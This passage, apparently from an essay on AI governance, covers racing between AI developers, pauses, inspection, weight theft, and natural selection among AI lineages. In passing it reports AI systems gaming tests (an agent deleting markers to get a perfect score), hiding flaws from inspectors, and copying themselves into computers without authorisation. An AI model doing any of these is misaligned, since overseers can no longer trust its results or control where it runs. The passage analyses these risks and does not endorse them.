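If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level $s$ depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second team. The second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety below $s-\Delta$, so overtaking is worth less than $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$, so the second team has no reason to overtake if $s-\Delta$ is no more than that. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. With $e$ at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

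The formulas give these chances of disaster when $e$ is 0.5:

| What each team knows | $\mu=1$, two teams | $\mu=1$, five teams | $\mu=6$, two teams | $\mu=6$, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 55.6% | 72.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

With $\mu$ at 1, extra teams make the race more dangerous regardless of what the teams know. With $\mu$ at 6, extra teams more than double the risk if everyone's capability is public, but reduce it if each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

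The teams are safest when they know nothing, but if they do know something, it is less clear whether they should share it. In the table, sharing lowers the risk when $\mu$ is 1 and raises it when $\mu$ is 6. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the first system settles the contest, precautions always slow a team down, and no government intervenes. They also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so an extra team adds danger only through the teams' incentives. In the earlier calculation with five independent lineages, each extra lineage was another chance of an accident.

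The model also doesn't depend on whether the teams' systems resemble each other. Similarity might even make a race worse, because developers that copy each other's methods will probably have similar capabilities, and teams are more tempted to cut corners when the gaps between them are small.

Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence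 as well.

Both effects are plausible. A race to the top would contradict the model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down, but it can work only for precautions that recruits and customers can see. A company gets little credit for spending an extra month looking for hidden flaws if nobody outside can tell that it did.

### Slowing down alone

The obvious way out of a race is for everyone to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a signed statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the means to do this. The statement describes companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

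Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* explaining that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

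Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run probably does little to delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimated delay of only two to three days, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic continued its research.

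Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay if it continues throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

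None of these figures isolates the effect of having many developers, since a company with no rivals would also lose little time if it postponed one training run and continued its research. The figures also leave out the purpose of the six-week delay. If Anthropic's weights are harder to steal in January, the delay was useful even if it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only three days.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if it gets there first, and 60% if a rival does. It would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Every developer can think this way about itself, though most must be wrong. But they could all prefer a joint pause if it raised the chance above 80%.

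But a joint pause requires each company to know that the others have really stopped. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Why each extra party makes agreement harder

Suppose several developers negotiate a pause, and it can last only as long as the least patient of them will accept. If each one's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, the average length of the pause is

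$$\frac{12}{N+1}\ \text{months}$$

where $N$ is the number of developers. That is four months with two developers, two months with five and one month with eleven. An additional party can shorten the pause but never lengthen it. If the pause goes ahead without the least patient developer, that developer can spoil it for everyone, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because real negotiators influence each other. A company that would refuse to sign first might accept a long pause once its main rivals have signed.

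The number of parties also isn't the same as the number of lineages. One American law could bind every American developer, however many kinds of model they had. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

The longer a slowdown lasts, the more parties have to agree to it. The leading company can slow down for a few weeks by itself, but a slowdown of several months has to include the other American companies. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of more than a year probably has to include Chinese companies too. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause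 as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first, but wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is an example of what a large group could accept. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society groups. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

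Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Their absence matters more than the number of signatories, because a pause among those who signed would leave Google and every Chinese developer free to continue.

The commitments are also cautious. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to have a way of shutting models down, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting serious incidents. They set no common limit on risk and don't agree to a pause. This is consistent with the idea that a large group can agree only on what its most reluctant member will accept, but a smaller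 group might have written something just as weak.

The promise to disclose capabilities could backfire, because in the racing model a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. But the model doesn't include the benefits of disclosure, such as giving governments a chance to notice a dangerous system in time.

### Why each lineage needs its own inspection

Inspectors can put the same test questions to every model, but they can't assume the results will be the same. One model's refusal to help design a biological weapon is weak evidence that another model with different training data and fine-tuning would refuse too. A test may also need changes to work on a different kind of system. For example, a test that looks for danger signs in a model's written reasoning is useless for a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

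Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, carries over even less easily. Suppose researchers build a detector for a pattern of numbers that appears whenever a model is deceiving a user. Models that start training from different random numbers develop different internal patterns, so the same pattern in another model might relate to cooking. The researchers would have to find the new model's deception pattern and check that a detector for it worked.

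Some of this work may become easier. Gröger and colleagues found that more capable models increasingly treat the same things as closely related, which might help researchers adapt a detector from one model to another. Products based on the same model should also need less separate work, although fine-tuning can add flaws that the base model didn't have.

Inspectors also need to know how a developer works. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as employees. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Each company would then need a team of evaluators who knew its methods, and a company with several very different models might need more than one team.

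If there aren't enough good inspectors, dissimilar lineages will each get a less thorough inspection. Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of a hidden dangerous flaw, and all the available inspectors working together would find such a flaw 80% of the time, with each fifth of their effort having the same independent chance of finding it.

| Lineages and inspectors | Chance that at least one flaw escapes notice |
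|---|---|
| One lineage, whether one company sells it or five do | 2.0% |
| Five independent lineages, five times as many inspectors | 9.6% |
| Five independent lineages, the original inspectors divided among them | 31.4% |

In the last row, each inspection finds a flaw only 27.5% of the time. So if one flawed system is enough for a disaster, diversity among systems raises the risk even when developers cooperate fully. But the chance that every system in use has an unnoticed flaw is 2% with a single lineage and about one in 500,000 with five lineages and divided inspectors.

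Differences between AI systems can also help inspectors find flaws. If four models refuse a request and the fifth complies, inspectors know to investigate the discrepancy. Five copies of a flawed model would all comply, and inspectors might not realise anything was wrong.

### More places to steal from

Every organisation that holds a model's weights is a possible target for theft. If each has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 23% with five holders and 40% with ten. A thief would then have a powerful model without having made any commitment to use it safely.

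Theft is a greater risk when companies hold similar models. If five companies hold copies of the same advanced model, a thief can get it from whichever company has the weakest security. When their models differ, the easiest one to steal may not be the most dangerous.

Merging the companies would not necessarily solve this. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if western countries combined their AGI development. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, a larger budget and probably the US government's help. It would also be a more attractive target, so attackers might try harder and start sooner, and they could still get in through any of its many employees and buildings.

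Davidson and Hadshar think the weights of a single project would be harder to steal, but they can't tell whether this would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them. They expect centralising to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources for a serious attempt. The US government could also require several projects to meet a high standard of security, or provide that security itself.

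### Would one western project be safer?

A single project would have no western rivals, although teams within it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could provide some of the same benefit while leaving several companies in place. They also note that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, and a single project would lose these incentives.

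The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. In the racing model, a leader with a larger $\Delta$ can also take more precautions.

Several things could cancel that advantage. China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if American politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they might find it politically difficult to pause later, even with a comfortable lead.

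Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. The project would control more resources than any one of several competitors, and it would probably be closer to the US government. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI.

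A well-designed project could share access to its models and accept independent oversight. But it would do so as a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to offer good products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules later.

Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but they are very uncertain. The judgment depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Suppose centralising removed a fifth of that risk but added five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the misalignment risk at 10% should then oppose centralising, because it would reduce that risk by only two points, while someone who put it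 at 50% should support it, because the reduction would be ten points.

Davidson and Hadshar also think that the choice between a single project and several companies matters less than how well either is governed. Several well-regulated companies could be safer than a single project that answered to nobody, but the reverse could be true if the project were accountable and the companies badly regulated.

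### The case for several powers

Supporters of a multipolar world add that people behave well partly because they depend on others who can criticise them or refuse to work with them. A project that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would escape that pressure, and it might attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Even if its leaders were kind, everyone else would be at their mercy. Limiting the world to one project could also require intrusive surveillance to make sure nobody was secretly building a rival.

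Opponents usually reply that a few projects offer only weak protection, because three large developers could collude and are still very few compared with the billions of people they would affect. They also say that rivals who can restrain each other can push each other into a race. Both replies are reasonable, but it doesn't follow from either that a single project would be easier to restrain.

If there were several powers, people could also form the coalitions with AI systems that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe, unless the systems made a deal that left people out.

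Supporters also hope that AI will make large agreements much easier to negotiate and enforce, because AI assistants could find terms acceptable to hundreds of parties and watch for violations. Simple programs could even check each other's code before committing to an agreement. This is much harder for neural networks, because nobody can reliably infer a network's intentions from its weights.

### Many developers or unlike systems?

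Most of the evidence about racing and agreement concerns the number of developers. Two hypothetical arrangements show how different the problems would be if only one kind of diversity were present:

| | Five companies build on the same open model | One company builds five unlike models |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Five rivals, probably with similar capabilities | No outside rival, though internal teams may compete |
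| Pausing | Five companies have to agree | One company decides |
| Inspection | Much of the work on the base model carries over | Each model needs its own |
| Theft | Five companies to break into | One company, but a thief might take all five models |
| Power | Divided among five companies | Concentrated in one |

Only the second arrangement offers much protection against a flaw in a base model.

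Having different kinds of AI systems can make agreement harder in one respect, because a common rule may not fit them all. For example, a rule that developers must wait 60 days after training a model is clear enough if training ends, but it would be much harder to apply to a system that keeps learning while people use it. Governments could write separate rules for such systems, but developers would then have a reason to choose whichever design had the weakest rules.

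## Would competition among many lineages favour dangerous traits?

Competition can make developers less careful, and it also affects which AI systems people copy. If people mostly copy the successful ones, the traits that made them successful become more common, even if nobody wanted those traits. This is natural selection, and it can change a population only if its members differ.

### How selection works

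Natural selection needs four conditions:

- Copying. Something makes new copies of the members of a population.
- Variation. The members differ.
- Inheritance. A copy tends to resemble the original.
- Unequal success. Some kinds leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

Evolution by selection does not require DNA. The biologist Rob Brooks argues in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that AI models already meet the conditions for it, since people can copy them, their designs and training data vary, and people reuse the versions that perform well. He adds that every new model increases the variation available to selection.

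Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use have a trait that leads people to copy them 20% more often per round than the others. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Agents with the trait become the majority when $1.2^n>99$, which first happens after $n=26$ rounds.

| Rounds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the trait | 1% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 53.6% | 98.9% |

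If a round takes a month, a rare trait becomes the usual one in a little over two years. But if every agent had the trait at the start, or none did, its share would not change.

The speed depends on how much the agents differ in success. Let $p_i$ be the share of agents of kind $i$, $w_i$ the number of copies each of them leaves per round, and $\bar w$ the average for all agents. After one round the share of kind $i$ is $p_iw_i/\bar w$, so the average has changed by

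$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\sum_i p_iw_i^2}{\bar w}-\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, published a more general version in which only the heritable part of the variance counts. In the example, average success rises by 0.0004 in the first round, when 99% of the agents are alike. It would rise by 0.0091, 23 times as much, if half of them had the trait.

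So harmful selection also depends on diversity, but only on differences that affect how often models are copied. If people copy two models equally often, selection won't act on the differences between them, even if their designs are entirely different.

The same variation can help people get rid of a bad trait. Suppose half of all agents flatter their users. After one round of copying, the flatterers' share rises to 52.4% if people copy them 10% more often than the rest, and falls to 47.4% if people copy them 10% less often.

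Biologists disagree about whether today's AI fits the theory. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current language models as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models don't reproduce independently. However, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection doesn't need reproduction, because it can also act on what persists. A company that withdraws every chatbot its customers complain about will end up with chatbots that avoid complaints, even if it never copies one.

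### Futures that nobody chose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that give up everything unprofitable, such as art, play and perhaps consciousness, and so outcompete minds that keep these things. In his view, stopping selection from removing what people value would require coordination strong enough to control how every kind of mind evolves.

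Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies usually won fights over territory with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this.

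A world government or a strong agreement between states could stop the pressure. Assadi adds that a strong advantage for defence could too, because it would let each community ignore its competitors. If each of these three has a 60% chance of failing to appear, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of having none is about 22%.

Societies have also made many choices that competition would not favour. Assadi mentions that countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make those countries more competitive. Such choices may be easier while people are rich and technology changes too quickly for selection to catch up.

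*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems that companies might soon build. Hendrycks argues that selection acts on systems that compete and vary, and that it usually favours selfish species over those that are altruistic towards others. He therefore expects the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly to describe any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, even if no system intends this. For example, an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, because people lose some control.

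People can also select a bad trait by accident. Suppose one trading agent earns 10% a year legally and another earns 12% through fraud that nobody notices. Customers who see only the returns will copy the second agent.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, AI is evolvable when its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on an open environment, and human control erodes.

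The three researchers expect selfish behaviour when evolution happens in the wild, but they don't object to all artificial evolution. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from Steels's academy, calls evolution inside an isolated "sandbox" an interesting way to find better solutions.

Their evidence comes partly from Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that some of Ray's programs evolved into parasites, which left out the resource-intensive copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared later, followed by cheats that took advantage of them, although Ray had not programmed any of these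 behaviours.

Selection can even produce the ability to copy. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs, none designed to reproduce. Mutation and interaction between pairs of programs eventually produced some that could copy themselves. Programs that evaluated a polynomial correctly got more chances to interact, and so to copy.

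When Richards also added a penalty for running, programs became more likely to stop early during the arithmetic test but keep running during interactions, when they could copy themselves. Stopping early just reduced the penalty, so this wasn't deception, but it shows that selection can produce programs that behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

Most self-copying programs are much less worrying. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out that computer viruses and worms copy themselves but don't evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched three billion random sequences in the digital-life system Avida and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most, but not all, of these could evolve. Tierra produced parasites, but then its evolution stalled. These experiments are good evidence that cheating arises easily when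 programs copy themselves in a shared space, but weak evidence that it keeps growing more dangerous.

AI might not stall in the same way, because its variation doesn't have to be random. A system could pass on what it has learned or search the internet for useful code. Developers can also merge models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that language models merged from several specialists outperformed all their parents, provided the method kept each parent's strongest contribution. Merging can therefore bring useful traits from different lineages together in one model, and it could combine dangerous traits in the same way.

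Gilestro also found that lineages lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions, but not when they have only drifted apart. Some kinds of difference could therefore keep a bad trait from spreading through mergers, much as the inability to interbreed keeps genes from spreading between species.

### What imperfect control does

The three researchers call for central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that they want this control to be "absolute and complete", because anything less selects for systems that escape. They compare this to bacteria evolving resistance when an antibiotic doesn't kill them all.

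Inspection can make a trait decline even if people copy agents with that trait more often. Suppose a trait leads people to copy an agent 20% more often, and inspectors remove 30% of the agents with that trait before each round. The remaining agents leave $1.2\times 0.7=0.84$ copies for every copy that an ordinary agent leaves, so the trait declines. It declines whenever inspectors remove more than a sixth of these agents each round.

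But a few of the agents might also have a second trait that hides the first from inspectors. These agents would still leave 1.2 copies, 43% more than the agents that inspectors can recognise. Without inspection, hiding would bring no advantage. So imperfect control can suppress the visible form of a dangerous trait while favouring a hidden form, if one exists or can arise.

### Is today's AI domesticated?

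In 2025 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it went "feral", reproducing without human supervision.

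In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry explains the difference. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders rarely let a dog reproduce if it attacks people, so dogs have become friendly. But breeders have also made some dogs aggressive towards other animals, so domestication produces the traits breeders want, which aren't always harmless.

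Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in a shorter letter in *PNAS* in July 2026, that today's AI is domesticated in this sense. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems. The three *PNAS* authors had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which of its agents reproduce.

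He is right about that, but people's control over the tests did not prevent cheating. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that would have exposed it. Breeders get whatever scores well on their tests, which can differ from what they want.

Another dispute is about open models, which anyone can download and alter. The *PNAS* paper argues that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He adds that breeders with different tastes should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

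That is a good argument for diversity among the people who choose, as long as their choices differ. A hospital and a games company may want different agents, but both might keep whichever agent is hardest to stop using. Every breeder would then select for the same trait.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even careful breeding can fail. As AI systems become more complex, people will judge them by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. For example, a system that passes 10,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.03%, since a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. At a million uses a day, it would fail about 300 times daily.

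In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But a breeder who misjudges a dog can usually find out from its first bite, and one bite doesn't endanger everyone. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a language model may write deceptive text because people do, but that it has no interests of its own and its future copying doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. He thinks selection currently works against deception, because companies retrain models that show it. This probably holds for deception that companies notice. But if a model passes a safety test because it hides a flaw, and its developer builds the next model from it, its copying depended on deception, whether or not it has interests.

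Boudry thinks selfish drives would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. That may be true of a complex drive that evolves from nothing, but selection can spread an existing trait much faster, as the 26-round example shows. If language models have already learned from human writing how to deceive, as Boudry suggests, that ability wouldn't have to evolve from nothing.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. An agent that copies itself once doesn't start an evolving population, but if its copies vary and the most evasive ones survive, people no longer control what reproduces.

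Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how near the danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects feral AI to be hard to eradicate but not to end civilisation. Computer security has kept up with viruses for decades, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people could use domesticated AI to hunt the feral kind.

Other biological precedents are less comforting. Cyanobacteria produced oxygen that made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier organisms, without intending to harm them. Boudry himself notes that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. Parasites depend on living hosts, but an AI population that had its own power and computers might not depend on people.

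### Losing influence without a rebellion

Selection could also harm people even if every AI system did what its users wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over important parts of society until people could no longer recover it. This would not require a sudden breakthrough or an AI system seizing power.

Much of people's influence comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. A company that asks a person to approve every decision may also lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately, and would then have to copy its rival or close.

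In this case competition selects among companies and governments, and AI is one of the things that make them successful. Using the same aligned AI model everywhere would not stop this competition, and neither would using different models if each helped its owner manage without people. Common rules or fewer competitors might help, and *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination and regulation as well as much more research.

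*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. The objection is reasonable, since mass unemployment might lead to strikes, new laws or a financial crisis that slowed AI down. But such a reaction would have to come while governments still depended on the protesters.

### Would more lineages make selection stronger?

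More lineages provide more variation, but this strengthens selection only if the lineages compete for the same things. Suppose that failure in the earlier example means producing a variant that spreads by evading control. Each of the five independent lineages then has a 10% chance of producing one, and there is a 41% chance that at least one does. If all five compete for the same users and computers, that variant could take over the whole population. If each lineage stays within a separate network and market, the variant could take over only its own lineage, and an average of 10% of the population would be lost.

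Keeping lineages separate doesn't reduce the chance that a dangerous variant appears somewhere, so it offers little protection if one escaped population is enough to cause disaster. It does prevent the variant from replacing the other lineages, which people could then use to contain it. This resembles Assadi's defensive advantage, since a community can keep a safer but less competitive system if its rivals can't force it to change.

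Diversity is also less likely to lead to danger when people firmly control copying. A laboratory's archive of a hundred different agents contains plenty of variation for selection to act on, but people decide which traits it favours. A dozen companies whose agents could copy themselves freely would be in a much worse position, despite having far fewer lineages.

Conversely, a single lineage can still contain variation. A million agents could run on the same model but have different instructions, memories and tools. Selection among the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents acted on differences of this kind. If users copied the settings that worked best for them, selection could make a monoculture more manipulative even if the model's weights stayed the same.

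*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should look at the whole system around a model. It lists five features to check: whether the system can create new instances, whether changes persist in them, how new variants arise, what determines which ones succeed, and what access they have to computers and other resources. A world with ten carefully controlled models could have far fewer of these features than a world with one model.

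Competition can also destroy the diversity it depends on. In the 26-round example, nearly all the agents have the same trait after 50 rounds. An open market, unlike a MAP-Elites archive, does not protect the kinds that spread more slowly. If many AI lineages compete for the same customers, the kind that spreads best may replace the others, leaving neither the safety of a carefully chosen system nor the protection of several different ones.

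## Can AI systems be kept different under common oversight?

Competition alone may not keep AI systems different for long, so governments or developers might have to keep them different deliberately. For this to work, the separate lineages of AI systems have to fail independently, because a second lineage gives no protection if it fails along with the first. Someone also has to be able to stop a dangerous lineage before the harm spreads, because otherwise each new lineage adds another way for a disaster to start.

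| Arrangement | Differences it preserves | Who can stop a lineage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project builds several unlike systems | Data and algorithms, if the project pays for them | The project's managers or their government | Several development programmes, and great power in one place |
| One project trains a base model and many companies adapt it | Fine-tuning and products | The project, and each company for its own product | A flaw in the base model can reach everyone |
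| Several governments run one AGI project | Whatever its contractors do differently | The member governments | Slow decisions and a near-monopoly |
| Several developers work under common licensing and testing | Data, algorithms and management | A regulator, or the developer itself | Racing, and a separate inspection for each lineage |
| Developers release open weights | Fine-tuning and uses | Nobody, once people have downloaded the weights | Harm that nobody can undo |
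| Communities fit AI systems to their own norms | Values and behaviour | Many overlapping authorities | Constant negotiation and enforcement |

### One project with several designs

A single project could train one system on human writing and another mainly in simulated worlds, and keep the two teams apart. The project's management could still halt all the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project have its own auditors in addition to government oversight. A team with no part in managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development.

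The project would have to aim for systems that fail in different cases. Two medical systems can disagree about which disease a patient has and both be wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* therefore looks at how often accurate models are wrong together, rather than how often they give different answers.

A single project probably wouldn't keep its weaker designs for long. In the online discussion of Forethought's essay on a single western AGI project, one participant gives the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups tried different reactor designs in the 1960s. Supporters of one design, the doughnut-shaped tokamak, then argued for building one big machine instead of many small ones, and won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another participant estimates that about half of this century's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s. A third replies that fusion was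 probably just hard, and that the field centralised for that reason.

An AI project might keep several designs as long as nobody knew which would be best. Once one was clearly ahead, the project's managers would be under pressure to move everyone to it, even though it might have a flaw nobody had found yet.

### One base model and many companies

Another participant in the discussion suggests dividing the work between a single "Pre-Training Project" and more than five companies. The project would train the base models and assess whether they could cause a global catastrophe. It would also do any further training needed for those tasks, such as building agents that carry out AI research, but nothing else. The companies would then fine-tune the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

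Western companies would no longer race to train larger base models, because only the project could train them. Customers could still choose between suppliers. The project would not be allowed to charge them monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics, though the proposer admits it is not yet clear whether such limits would hold. Forethought's essay mentions similar limits for a centralised project, such as a ban on buying advertisements or investing in media companies. Even with these limits, the project would have the most capable research agents first.

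When companies fine-tune the same base model, the flaws in their products are not fully independent. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw that fine-tuning doesn't remove, and each company has an independent 5% chance of adding another. With six companies, the chance that at least one product is flawed is 34%, compared with 14.5% for a single company. The chance that every product is flawed can't fall below 10%, however many companies join.

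A project that supplies models to several companies does better when the models have to be stopped. If the models run on the project's own servers, the project can cut off every company at once. If it gives the companies the weights, it has to rely on them to stop when told to.

If a second pre-training project used an unrelated base model, the chance that both base models are flawed would fall to 1%. One participant in the discussion thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the second lineage provided nearly all the protection against total failure.

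### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that several democracies jointly own an AGI project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

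Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, members would need the project's approval to train any frontier model outside it that takes more than $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations to train. Inspectors would check that the model couldn't automate much AI research. A threshold like this could miss a smaller model distilled from a large one, since distillation takes much less computing power.

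The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could also block any major decision, because the other members couldn't reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

Two technical safeguards would give the other founders more power. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would also make theft harder. If spies had an independent 20% chance of stealing each founder's part, they would get six or more parts about 0.3% of the time. If each founder held a complete copy, they would get at least one 87% of the time. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, so a thief could still attack a data centre.

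The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of using its switch by mistake in a given year, there would be a 37% chance of at least one needless shutdown that year. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here the overcautious member decides for everyone. A needless shutdown is tolerable if the alternative is letting a dangerous system run.

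Forethought's author suspects that the United States wouldn't accept such switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A small country could then slow a dangerous system but not stop it.

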